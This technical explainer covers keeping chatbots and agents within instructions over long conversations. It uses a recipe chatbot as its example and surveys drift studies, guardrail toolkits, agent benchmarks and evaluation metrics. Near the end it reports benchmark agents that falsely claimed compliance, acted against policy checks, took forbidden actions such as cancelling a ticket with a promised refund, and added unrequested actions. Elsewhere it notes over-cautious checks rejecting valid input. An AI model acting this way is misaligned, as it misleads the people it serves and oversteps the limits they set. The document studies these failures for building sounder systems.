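Li and colleagues wrote 100 instructions that a program could check, such as "Always reply in French". They replaced the partner's message with a test question at each of eight rounds and scored the answer. Compliance fell significantly within the eight rounds for both Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones still become less compliant as a conversation continues.

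Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested eleven more recent models in conversations of 50 turns, using rules of form and style taken from real users' requests. A reply counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force at that turn. Accuracy fell as follows between the first turn and the last:

| Rules given | Average drop, all models | Drop for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
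|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

The last row overstates drift, because the models had one rule to follow at the first turn and three at the last. The first row is a fairer measure, and it suggests that even a good model follows a single fixed rule less reliably as the conversation goes on, though it declines much less than a weak one. The judge was another language model, and when the team checked it, it had wrongly rejected about one in nine compliant replies.

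Personas can fade faster. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Four models rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages, 14 of them from the student. The recipe chatbot's warm tone would probably hold up better, because playing someone with a disorder goes against the models' usual manner and is harder than being warm.

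Facts and requirements that arrive gradually cause a related problem. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. They split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. For example, the user might begin a math problem with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later mention that Jay's snowballs melt.

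Models performed 39% worse on average when a request was split across several turns than when they received it all at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message restored performance to 95% of the original, so dividing the request into pieces did little harm by itself. Over several turns, the models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early, and keep relying on it even after new information contradicted it.

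Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and measured the gap between good and bad runs:

$$U = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

Here $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores. The gap more than doubled in the gradual conversations, while the score of a good run fell by only 16%. Setting the temperature to zero did not solve the problem, because one different word early can change the rest of the conversation. Translation, which a model can do a few sentences at a time, showed no loss. Explaining one cooking step at a time should be similarly safe, but adjusting a whole recipe is not. A user who asks for pancakes, then mentions having no eggs, and then says there are six guests may get quantities based on an earlier guess.

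A model can also break earlier requirements while meeting later ones. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) tested six models on 542 programming tasks. After writing the first version of each program, the model was asked for changes over seven more turns, such as checking for invalid input. The team ran the original tests after every turn. By the eighth turn, 40% to 73% of tasks had lost behavior that used to work, depending on the model. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4%. All six models are now old, so current ones presumably lose less.

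Ma and colleagues classified 384 of the failures by hand. Conflicts between new and old requirements caused 55.7% of them, and lost context caused 21.1%. The most common conflict was excessive caution, in which a new check rejected input that the program was supposed to accept. Similarly, if the recipe chatbot's designer added a rule about food safety, the chatbot might begin refusing to discuss medium-rare steak.

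Some evidence is more encouraging. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift leveled off instead of growing without limit. *PASK* (2026) tested how well models detected what a user needed. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 85.6 in the first four turns to 89.2 in turns 9 to 12, presumably because the conversation contained more information about the user by then. A longer history can therefore help a model detect what the user needs even as it weakens an instruction about style.

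### Fixed settings and changing ones

A warm tone should last for the whole conversation, like the question rates that See and colleagues set with one code per dialogue. Vocabulary difficulty, however, may need to change at any turn. The next reply should use simpler words if the user asks what "fold in" means, and it can use harder ones if the user turns out to know the basics.

Each reply that complies with a setting gives the model another good example to imitate, but once the setting changes, all those replies are examples of the old one. In Canaverde and colleagues' tests, replacing a rule immediately brought accuracy back to its first-turn level, but accuracy then often fell faster than it had after the first rule.

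### Retcon: relabeling the history

*Retcon* (Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn mismatched replies into useful examples. Before each new reply, the software rewrites the prompt so that every earlier reply comes after an instruction it satisfied. The name is the term in serial fiction for changing a story's established past.

Their chatbot talks to people learning English and has to reply at a requested level of the Common European Framework, which runs from A1 for beginners through A2, B1, B2 and C1 to C2. The recipe chatbot could use the same scale. Suppose its designer wants level A2 throughout, and an attribute classifier measures the first three replies as follows:

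| Reply | Level requested | Level measured | Instruction in the rewritten history |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A2 | A2 | Reply at level A2 |
| Second | A2 | B2 | Reply at level B2 |
| Third | A2 | B1 | Reply at level B1 |
| Fourth | A2 | Not yet written | Reply at level A2 |

In an ordinary prompt, the second reply is a misleading example because it suggests that "A2" allows difficult language. Relabeling makes it a correct example of B2. The user never sees these instructions.

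Retcon also provides more labeled replies per example conversation written in advance. An ordinary example conversation ends with one instruction and one reply that satisfies it, so ten conversations provide ten labeled replies. Kogan and colleagues labeled every other turn, so ten conversations of 20 turns provided about 100, plus those in the current conversation.

They wrote 20 conversations by hand, used half as examples and tested a Gemini Pro model on the other half. For each method, the model wrote 2,520 replies, covering all six levels and histories of 0 to 20 turns. The measure was the mean squared error:

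$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(E(x_j) - g_j\right)^2$$

Here $g_j$ is the requested level for reply $x_j$, $E(x_j)$ is the level that the classifier measured, and neighboring levels are one unit apart. The square root of this error gives a typical miss in levels:

| Method | Sample conversations | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 0 | 1.62 | 1.27 levels |
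| Retcon | 0 | 0.82 | 0.91 levels |
| Ordinary examples, best result | 8 | 0.66 | 0.81 levels |
| Retcon, best result | 4 | 0.54 | 0.74 levels |

Retcon beats the best ordinary examples by less than a tenth of a level, which is a small difference in practice. Its improvement without any sample conversations is larger and more useful, since a builder gets it without writing anything. Adding more ordinary examples did not close the gap, and the error with 100 labeled replies was 0.70.

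A schema fixed the output format in every condition but did not affect how hard the English was, and the typical reply still missed its target difficulty level by at least 0.7.

The experiment covered only one model, one language and one task. The earlier turns were written in advance, so the model never had to continue from its own mistakes. They also deliberately ranged from A1 to C2, which probably favored Retcon, because labels turn such a mixed history from confusing into very informative. A real session held at A2 would contain few examples of any other level.

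Retcon also needs a classifier to rate the chatbot's replies during the conversation, which is easy for word counts but harder for warmth. Kogan and colleagues used the same classifier to label the history and score the results, so the model could have learned the classifier's errors. When a language expert checked the classifier, its mean squared error was under 0.4, which is not negligible next to 0.54.

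### Comparing the other remedies

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction. Leins and colleagues compared three kinds of message, each of which the software added to the prompt for one reply and then removed:

| Added message | Final symptom rating | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder of the persona | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| The full persona description again | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
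| A new instruction about whatever had drifted | 18.9 | 87% |

All the versions started at about 26 to 27, so none of the messages stopped the drift completely. With the targeted instruction, most of the fall came before the first correction. Repeating the description or the reminder five times instead of three made little difference, and waiting until the ratings showed drift was no better than following a fixed schedule. The content of the message mattered more, so "Your last two replies gave three steps each; give one" should work better than repeating all the recipe chatbot's rules. But the targeted version takes much more computation, because four models rated every four messages and another call wrote the correction.

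Repetition helped less when facts arrived gradually. Laban and Hayashi had the user restate all earlier information at each turn, which raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 65%. The model scored 93% when it got the whole request at once. In single prompts, *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that a prominent reminder restored compliance with format rules to 90–100%, but became unreliable when several rules applied together. Reminders add only some extra tokens, so they are worth trying first, but a builder shouldn't expect them to settle conflicts between rules.

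Shortening the history removes old replies that the model would otherwise imitate. Huang and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on real conversations. When they replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, or kept only the latest exchange, the new replies were often as good as those written with the full history, and the models needed only about an eighth of the text. The summaries also made new replies about 25% shorter, which would suit the recipe chatbot. Shortening the history worked partly because 36.4% of the later user messages made sense on their own.

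Deleting earlier messages risks losing something the user will refer to later. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) points out that removing the chatbot's messages fails when the user's next message depends on them, as in "I'll try the second option you mentioned." A bad summary could also leave out an important detail, such as the user's nut allergy.

Important facts are safer in the software's own records than in the conversation history. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested this with 100-turn conversations in which small or older models had to track things like warehouse stock. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. Replacing the history with an exact record of the current state kept accuracy 52 to 59 percentage points higher. A separate program produced that record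 without errors, so the result is an upper limit for model-written summaries. The recipe chatbot's software could keep a similar record of the current step, the number of guests and any allergies.

Şenol also found that the failing models' replies remained fairly consistent and coherent, so a designer who reads a transcript only for fluency could miss this kind of failure.

Where a program can check the rule, checking and retrying has the best results. Ma and colleagues tested a version that compared each new program with the previous turn's test results. If the new one did worse, the software returned the last working version to the model and allowed one more attempt. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3:

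| Method | Pass rate at turn 1 | Pass rate at turn 8 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 87.6% | 75.8% | 11.8 |
| Restating earlier requirements | 91.2% | 80.1% | 11.1 |
| Checking and retrying | 91.1% | 87.9% | 3.2 |

The remedies began at turn 2, so the first-turn rates differ only by chance. Allowing for that difference, restating the requirements hardly reduced the average loss. Checking took about one extra attempt per eight-turn task. The software checked with the same tests that determined the final score, which made a good result more likely, but for a rule like "under 60 words", passing the test is also the goal. For warmth, the check would be a classifier, which makes errors.

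Training on long dialogues addresses the cause of drift. Li and colleagues attribute drift to models being trained mostly to continue texts or write single replies. Leins and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning that rewarded staying in character over several turns reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. But such training requires access to the model, suitable dialogues and a good measure of consistency, so customers of a hosted model mostly depend on the provider to do it.

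People who run an open model can also change its attention directly. Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, replaces the instructions' share of attention $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. If the instructions receive 10% of the attention, setting $k$ to 0.5 raises that to 32%. Split-softmax made Llama 2 follow instructions more consistently without lengthening the prompt, but stronger settings lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. Repeating the instructions had a similar drawback but worked better than split-softmax in later turns.

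### Why constrained decoding does not fade

A mask depends on the rule and the text of the current reply, not on the length of the conversation. As long as the software applies the mask, a forbidden token has zero probability at turn 50, just as at turn 1.

Even a fixed penalty on a token's score doesn't give this assurance. In an earlier example, a weight of −3 reduced the probability of "sauté" from 5% to 0.26%. If the user talks like a chef and the model's own probability for the word rises to 50%, the same penalty reduces it only to 4.7%, about eighteen times the earlier 0.26%. A mask would keep it at zero.

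Drift can still make masked replies worse, because a mask forces more awkward substitutes when the model assigns high probability to the forbidden words. Repeating the instruction in the prompt therefore still helps, even when a mask enforces the rule.

Masks also can't preserve facts or judgment. By turn 30, the model may overlook a nut allergy mentioned at turn 2 and fill in a correctly formatted order for walnut oil. If the model has to produce a trigger to open the order form, it can also become less reliable at doing that. The software can avoid this second problem by opening the form itself, for instance when the user presses an "I've run out" button.

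## Combining controls in one working chatbot

No single method meets all eight of the recipe chatbot's requirements, so a working chatbot needs several methods in sequence. The builder has to decide what to leave to the model and what to give to an ordinary program.

### From the user's message to the reply

Suppose the user has reached step 4, "Add the cream and simmer for five minutes", and writes, "What's simmer? Also I'm out of cream." The software could handle this message in five stages:

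1. The model fills in a short form under a schema: `{"step": 4, "actions": ["explain", "order"], "escalate": false}`. If the model completes the form, the software can read it.
2. A program compares the form with the recipe and with its own record of the conversation. It rejects step 9 of an eight-step recipe or a jump from step 4 to step 6. For an order, it opens the order form and leaves out products that contain anything the user is allergic to.
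3. The software gives the model the text of step 4 and an instruction to explain "simmer" warmly, in easy words and in under 60 of them. The model writes the message freely.
4. A checker reads the draft. Programs count the words and look for banned ones, and classifiers estimate the rest.
5. If the draft passes, the software sends it. If not, the model tries again, up to three drafts in all, and then the software sends a fallback message that somebody wrote in advance.

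The program in stage 2 catches impossible forms but not mistaken ones. If the model had put "next" instead of "explain", the form would have passed, and the user would have received step 5. Having the model write a short free-text draft before the form, as described earlier, should make such mistakes rarer.

The software should send some messages as stored text instead of having the model write them. For example, it should add "Your cream is on its way" only after the shop has confirmed the order, so that the chatbot never announces an order that doesn't exist. If "escalate" is true, the software skips the free writing and sends a fixed message, such as instructions for putting out a pan fire. A list of alarm words can trigger the same message when the model fails to flag the danger, but it will also trigger it for harmless phrases like "fire up the grill".

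| Requirement | Part that handles it | What the builder can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Valid order form | Schema, then a program that checks product and quantity | True of every completed form |
| No banned word | Program in stage 4 | True of every message sent |
| Under 60 words | Program in stage 4 | True of every message sent |
| One step per message | Only one step in the writing instruction; a classifier | Measured rate |
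| A question in about half the turns | Random draw before stage 3; a program looks for the question mark | Close to half over many messages |
| Beginner's vocabulary | Instruction and classifier | Measured rate |
| Warm tone | Instruction and classifier | Measured rate |
| No unsafe cooking advice | Recipe text, fixed emergency messages, a classifier | Known wording for the fixed messages; otherwise a measured rate at best |

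The second and third rows hold only if the fallback and the other stored messages also obey the rules. If a fair draw before each of 30 replies decides whether that reply asks a question, about 96% of sessions will have between 10 and 20 questions. The software can skip the draw in an emergency.

### What checking and retrying achieves

Suppose 10% of drafts break a rule, and the checker catches 90% of those but also wrongly rejects 5% of good drafts. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 break the rule, and the checker catches 90 of them. It also rejects 45 of the 900 good ones. That leaves 865 accepted drafts, of which 10 break the rule, or about 1.2%. In general,

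$$P(\text{broken} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{b(1-d)}{b(1-d) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

where $b$ is the share of drafts that break the rule, $d$ is the share of those that the checker catches, and $f$ is the share of good drafts that it rejects.

The checker rejects 13.5% of drafts, so allowing three attempts instead of one reduces use of the fallback from 13.5% of messages to $0.135^3$, or about 0.25%. Retrying doesn't lower the 1.2%, because every accepted draft has still passed only the same single check.

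| Checker | Bad drafts caught | Good drafts rejected | Accepted messages that break the rule | Three rejections in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that counts words | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Good classifier | 90% | 5% | 1.2% | 0.25% |
| Weaker classifier | 80% | 20% | 2.7% | 1.8% |

Small per-reply rates add up over a conversation. With the good classifier, about 29% of 30-reply sessions contain at least one message that breaks the rule, compared with 96% without a checker. About 7% of sessions contain a fallback.

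These figures assume that draft failures and checker mistakes are both independent. In practice, some user messages are harder to answer than others. Suppose drafts break the rule 5% of the time for nine user messages in ten and 55% of the time for the tenth. The average is still 10%, but three rejections in a row now happen 1.5% of the time, six times as often as before, and 1.5% of accepted drafts break the rule. The checker can also repeat a mistake. If it wrongly classifies "ghee" as an advanced word, it will probably reject all three drafts of any reply that needs the word.

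Telling the model why its draft failed should help, because the model then samples its second attempt from a different distribution. The software should also keep rejected drafts out of the stored conversation, where the model might imitate them.

False rejections add up when several classifiers can each block a message. If four classifiers each reject 5% of good drafts and their errors are independent, together they will reject about 19% of good drafts. It is therefore sensible to let only the important classifiers block a message. The software could record the tone score and send the message anyway, because a slightly cool reply does less harm than a late one when the user's onions are burning.

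A good fallback is short and useful on its own, such as "Here is the step again" followed by the recipe's text. It follows every rule, as long as the builder has checked the recipe's text against them, but it doesn't answer the user's question. If a user gets it twice in a row, the software should offer something else, such as a list of topics or a person to talk to.

### Replies approved in advance

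In the strictest version, the builder prepares every reply the user can see, say 300 of them, and the model only picks one by number, under a schema that allows no other output. Someone who knows food safety can read all 300 before launch. The tone, vocabulary and length of every sentence are then known in advance, which no other method in this design can offer.

The chatbot can still choose the wrong reply. "Yes, that's safe to eat", which is true of a banana with brown spots, would be a dangerous answer to a question about pink chicken. Each reply should therefore name its subject, as in "A banana with brown spots is safe to eat", so that a wrong choice looks irrelevant instead of misleading the user.

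If nobody wrote a reply to a question, such as one about air fryers, the chatbot can at best say that it has no answer. The list needs a reply for that case, just as the order form needs a "no order" option. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the older chatbots that worked this way as tightly controlled but rigid, and laborious to design and update.

A builder can also mix fixed and free text. Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2023), in *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*, interviewed 399 people with three chatbots. One asked only hard-coded questions, and the other two added follow-up questions that a GPT model wrote in response to each answer. People's answers did well on standard measures such as relevance and clarity, but rarely included specific motives or personal examples. Current models may probe better, but free text doesn't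 automatically make a conversation deeper. For the recipe chatbot, stored replies make sense for questions about raw meat, allergies and fire, where an exact answer matters more than a natural one.

### A model inside a scripted flow

Two well-known systems put a language model inside a script, but they divide the work between model and script differently. The first is NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia. Developers write flows, short scripts that pair a kind of user message with the chatbot's next step. When a message arrives, the software looks up similar examples, and the model uses them to summarize the message's meaning in a short phrase. If the phrase matches a flow, the software takes the next step from that flow. Otherwise, the model generates a next step. In either case, the model then writes the reply.

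The script thus fixes the next step only if the model has described the message correctly. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the toolkit's effectiveness as closely tied to its search for similar examples. A developer who has written a flow for "asks about raw chicken" can't be sure that the message "is it meant to be this pink?" will trigger it.

NeMo Guardrails can also check users' messages and the chatbot's replies. In Rebedea and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked 93% of harmful requests on its own and almost 99% with these checks, which also blocked 2% of helpful requests. A separate check of whether an answer followed from a source text was right only 80% of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

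Rasa, a chatbot software company, leaves less to the model. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's system, in which the model translates the conversation into commands from a list of seven, such as starting a flow, filling in a value, asking the user to clarify, and handing over to a person. If a travel chatbot asks whether the user is flying economy and the user answers "sadly", the model issues the command that sets "economy class" to true. The software validates the commands, runs the flow exactly as the developer wrote it, and replies with a stored template.

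A recipe flow might require an oven temperature before moving on to baking. The model could misread "two hundred" as Celsius when the user meant Fahrenheit, but it couldn't skip the question. A user also couldn't get the model to rewrite the flow, because no command does that. *ADL* (2025), which compares Rasa's system with a rival design language, likewise describes Rasa's system as strictly following predefined logic.

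| Part | NeMo Guardrails | Rasa's flows |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the message | The model; no guarantee | The model; the software accepts only valid commands, which may be the wrong ones |
| Choosing the next step | The script if a flow matches, otherwise the model | The script |
| Wording the reply | The model, with optional checks | A stored template, unless the developer turns on rephrasing |
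| Questions outside the script | The model improvises | Commands for small talk, looking up an answer, clarifying or handing over |

The optional rephrasing uses a model to make a template fit the conversation. For example, it can turn a general refusal into one that mentions the user's credit card. Bocklisch and colleagues warn that the new sentence may not keep the template's exact meaning, so a developer who turns on rephrasing can no longer guarantee the wording.

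They tested the system with GPT-4 on 71 scripted conversations about a bank account. It passed 95.8% of them, while an older design that sorts each message into a fixed category passed 47.9%. But the team had used those conversations as a guide while building both, and the tests covered few variations in phrasing. The results show that the flows can handle corrections and interruptions, but they don't measure how often the model will misread a real customer.

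The five-stage design above controls steps as the Rasa approach does and leaves wording free as NeMo Guardrails does. The recipe is already a script, so making the software follow it takes little extra work. The wording is free because a beginner's odd questions need more flexible answers than templates allow.

### How well agents keep to a policy

A builder can also skip the script and put the company's whole policy in the prompt, along with tools for reading and changing records. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of this arrangement. One language model plays a customer who wants, for instance, to return a water bottle or change a flight. The agent under test has to talk to the customer, follow the policy and call the right tools. A program then checks that the final database matches the only correct outcome and that the agent's messages contain the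 required facts, with no partial credit.

Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, created a set of tests that includes shop and airline tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. As of November 20, 2026, GPT-5.1 ranked first on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a leaderboard for the airline part of the second version, with 80.0%. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the March 2026 announcement of a third version, text agents with reasoning reach about 85%.

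Some of the recorded failures were due to errors in the test. For Princeton's *Benchmark* leaderboard, researchers removed 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because of wrong answer keys, unclear wording or similar problems. The best agent scored 83.1% on the other 26. The score can also overstate an agent's ability, because the right outcome for some tasks is to refuse and change nothing, and an agent that refuses every request passes those.

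Newer tests have longer or messier rules. In τ-Banking, described in Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the agent has to search 698 documents, and a typical task draws on about 19 of them. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) tests work on customer records in nine business areas. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) repeats each of 507 tasks from settings such as shops, hotels and car insurance. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) has agents do office work under company handbooks, with about 13 pass-or-fail criteria per task. The latest τ-Banking score comes from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

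| Test | Rules to follow | Best score | Passed on every repeated try |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM-Agent-Bench | Business rules for each task | 83.6% | – |
| τ²-bench, airline | One policy document | 80.0% | – |
| Thinkingbox-bench (Guy) | Policies for each business | 66.5% (Claude Opus 5) | 47.5%, twenty tries |
| τ-Banking | 698 documents | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) | 20.6%, four tries (GPT-5.5) |
| HANDBOOK.md | Handbooks of 20 to 124 pages | 36.2% | – |

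The best τ-Banking score was 25.5% in March 2026 and had doubled by December, although Sierra and Artificial Analysis ran the test separately. A single recipe is much simpler than a bank's procedures, so the recipe chatbot should do better than any of these scores.

The last column uses a measure that Yao and colleagues call pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of $k$ tries. If the agent succeeded in $c$ of $n$ trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

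$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the final score is the average over all tasks. With three successes in four trials, for example, the estimate is 75% for one try, 50% for two and zero for four. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every task in Guy's test, it would almost never succeed twenty times running. In fact it did so on nearly half the tasks, so it must be highly reliable on some and poor on others. A builder who runs each kind of request many times can find out which ones are safe to leave to the model.

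The failures follow patterns. Chen found that agents followed plausible requests that conflicted with the handbook, ran required checks but acted against the results, and claimed to have complied when they hadn't. Sierra found that many models did what the customer wanted but added unrequested extras, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement. In one of OpenRouter's examples, a small model looked up a ticket that nobody could cancel under the policy, canceled it and promised a refund, though it correctly refused in another run.

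A tool can prevent that kind of error if it enforces the rule itself. In τ-bench, the booking tools reject a payment card that isn't in the customer's profile, but they leave the baggage allowance to the agent. The recipe chatbot's order form already enforces the allergy rule this way.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared ways of detecting such errors. In 11 of the recorded conversations, the agent had made a database change that the rules forbade. A language-model judge passed 10 or 11 of them, even when given the policy document, and a stronger judge still passed 6. A simple program that compared whether a change should have happened with whether one did caught all 11. In a live service, the program needs a signal of whether a change should happen. For the recipe chatbot, the user's tap on a "confirm order" button would provide it.

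Im also tried adding checks that could stop or correct the agent during the conversation, but they didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. This is probably because the checks used a summary that omitted the order's status and the proof of the customer's identity, so they rejected valid requests. The recipe chatbot's checker would have a similar problem if it received only the draft, because it would need the recipe, the current step and the user's allergies to determine whether "now add the cream" is right.

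### A wrong answer that cost an airline money

Checks on tools don't cover what a chatbot tells people. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that people who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out requests after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the reduced fare.

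British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in February 2024 (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*). The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to double-check one part of the site against another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

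The ruling doesn't establish that a language model invented the policy, though people often cite the case as an example of this. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was. A model may have made up the answer, or the chatbot may have displayed a sentence that an employee had written. If an employee wrote it, approving replies in advance would not have helped unless someone had also compared them with the current policy. The recipe chatbot's makers could store each approved reply with the recipe step or safety rule it relies on, so that a change to either flags the other for review.

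## Testing whether a control works

The builder cannot guarantee four of the recipe chatbot's eight requirements (one step per message, a beginner's vocabulary, a warm tone and no unsafe advice) and can only measure how often the chatbot meets them. Each of the usual ways of measuring this can give a wrong answer for a different reason.

### The standard scores and what they miss

Researchers mostly score controlled text on whether it has the intended attribute, how fluent and varied it is, and how people rate it.

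Attribute accuracy is the share of outputs that a classifier judges to have the requested attribute. As Liang and colleagues describe, researchers usually train this classifier themselves, for instance on film reviews with known ratings.

The score is misleading if the classifier and the chatbot learned from the same labels, because the classifier then scores their shared mistakes as correct. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018), a paper on rewriting sentences in a different style, trained its scoring classifier on the same data as the systems it compared. On Amazon reviews, the classifier's scores had no correlation with human judgments. *Mix and Match* (2022) used one classifier to steer its text, so it also reported scores from classifiers that it hadn't used for steering. This precaution is now common, but it only helps if the other classifiers don't share the first one's mistakes.

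A weak classifier also limits the score that a good system can get. The sentiment classifier in *Attribute Alignment* (2021) was right about 88.5% of film reviews, so a system with perfect control over sentiment would have scored somewhere near 88%. (The classifier that Smith and colleagues used for 217 styles, which recognized only 13% of people's own replies, is an extreme case.) If a classifier accepts a share $s$ of the replies that have the attribute and a share $f$ of those that don't, and the true rate is $r$, the measured rate is

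$$m = rs + (1-r)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of warm replies and 20% of cool ones as warm. A chatbot's score can then range from 20%, if none of its replies are warm, to 90%, if all of them are. A score of 76% means that 80% of the replies are warm (0.9 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%). This correction works only if the classifier has the same error rates on the chatbot's replies as on the texts used to check it.

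Classifier labels are an unreliable test of control when the text is broken, because a classifier has to choose a label even for nonsense. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) tested methods for writing restaurant reviews with a given sentiment, cuisine and tense. It found that the standard classifier for this task tends to fall back on a default label when text is degraded, so it also used Claude Opus 4.7 to rate the outputs. One method, which works backward from a classifier to a control code, matched an average of 0.80 of the three attributes, while guessing would match about 1.2. None of its 20 outputs was a fluent review. Nine were repeated phrases or incoherent strings of words, and the rest were grammatical text about other things, such as city news.

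Fluency scores are supposed to catch such failures. The usual one is perplexity, which another language model computes from the probability it gives to each token:

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}\right)^{1/n}$$

If the four tokens of a short text have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is $64^{1/4}$, or about 2.8. On average, the scoring model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Perplexity measures predictability, although lower values are treated as more fluent. Repetitive text such as "Stir and stir and stir and stir" can therefore score better than a correct sentence about gochujang. The perplexity also depends on the scoring model, which is often the old GPT-2, known to be weak on African-American English.

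Researchers measure diversity by counting repeated phrases. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number. "Great job! Now add the salt" and "Great job! Now add the cream" contain ten two-word sequences, six of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.6. Self-BLEU measures how much a system's outputs overlap with one another, so a lower value means more variety. Random words would do very well on both measures. A cooking chatbot also has good reasons to repeat itself, since switching from "simmer" to "bubble gently" could confuse a beginner who has just learned the first term.

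Ratings by people avoid most of these problems, but people disagree. *CTRLEval* (2022) collected five ratings per text for each quality and measured agreement at about 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found that people's preferences differed more on style than on content. Raters also aren't cooking when they read a reply, so they may not mind things that would bother a cook.

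### Rules that a program can check

This disagreement doesn't arise when a program can apply the rule. IFEval tests 25 types of rule that a program can check, but current models score close to 100% on it. Its successors spread the rules over a conversation. According to *SEIF* (2026), Multi-IF has 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages, and models fail more often with each turn. *One Battle After Another* (2025) keeps IFEval's 541 topics but adds, changes and withdraws rules as the conversation goes on. Programs check nine of its twelve types of rule and a language model checks the other three.

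*ComplexIF*, from November 2026, puts the two kinds of checking side by side. It tested 14 models on conversations of up to ten user turns:

| Requirements | Checked by | Individual requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format rules, 1 to 3 per task | Programs | 37.5% on average | 25.1% on average, 48.4% for the best model |
| Tone, persona, audience and the like, about 7 per task | Mostly language models | 90.6% on average | 53.0% to 76.5% |

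Tone is probably not easier to control than format in general. Many of the format rules are unusual, such as putting a keyword at an exact position, while the other requirements resemble what users normally ask for. A builder can't use either figure to predict how often a chatbot will stay under 60 words.

A program can also measure something that only looks like the requirement. The Flesch Reading Ease score, which *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) uses to check reading level, is

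$$206.835 - 1.015 \cdot \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \cdot \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text, and most prose falls between 0 and 100. "Deglaze the pan" has three words and four syllables, so it scores 91, which counts as very easy, but few beginners would know what to do.

### How far model judges agree with people

Most researchers now use a language model to judge warmth or persona. Four studies compared such judges with human judges: *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behavior, and two on role-playing, *From Facts to Insights* (2026) and *Persona-Pruner* (2026).

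| Study | What the judge assessed | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* | Quality, genre, tone and style | 89.9% agreement | 91.6% agreement |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a reply broke a stated rule | 86.7% agreement, kappa 0.71 | 88.9% agreement, kappa 0.76 |
| *From Facts to Insights* | Role-play replies, by score | Correlation 0.82 and 0.84 | Correlation 0.88 |
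| *Persona-Pruner* | Role-play systems, by rank | Correlation 0.87 | – |

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. If two judges each call 90% of replies warm and agree on 90% of all replies, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.44.

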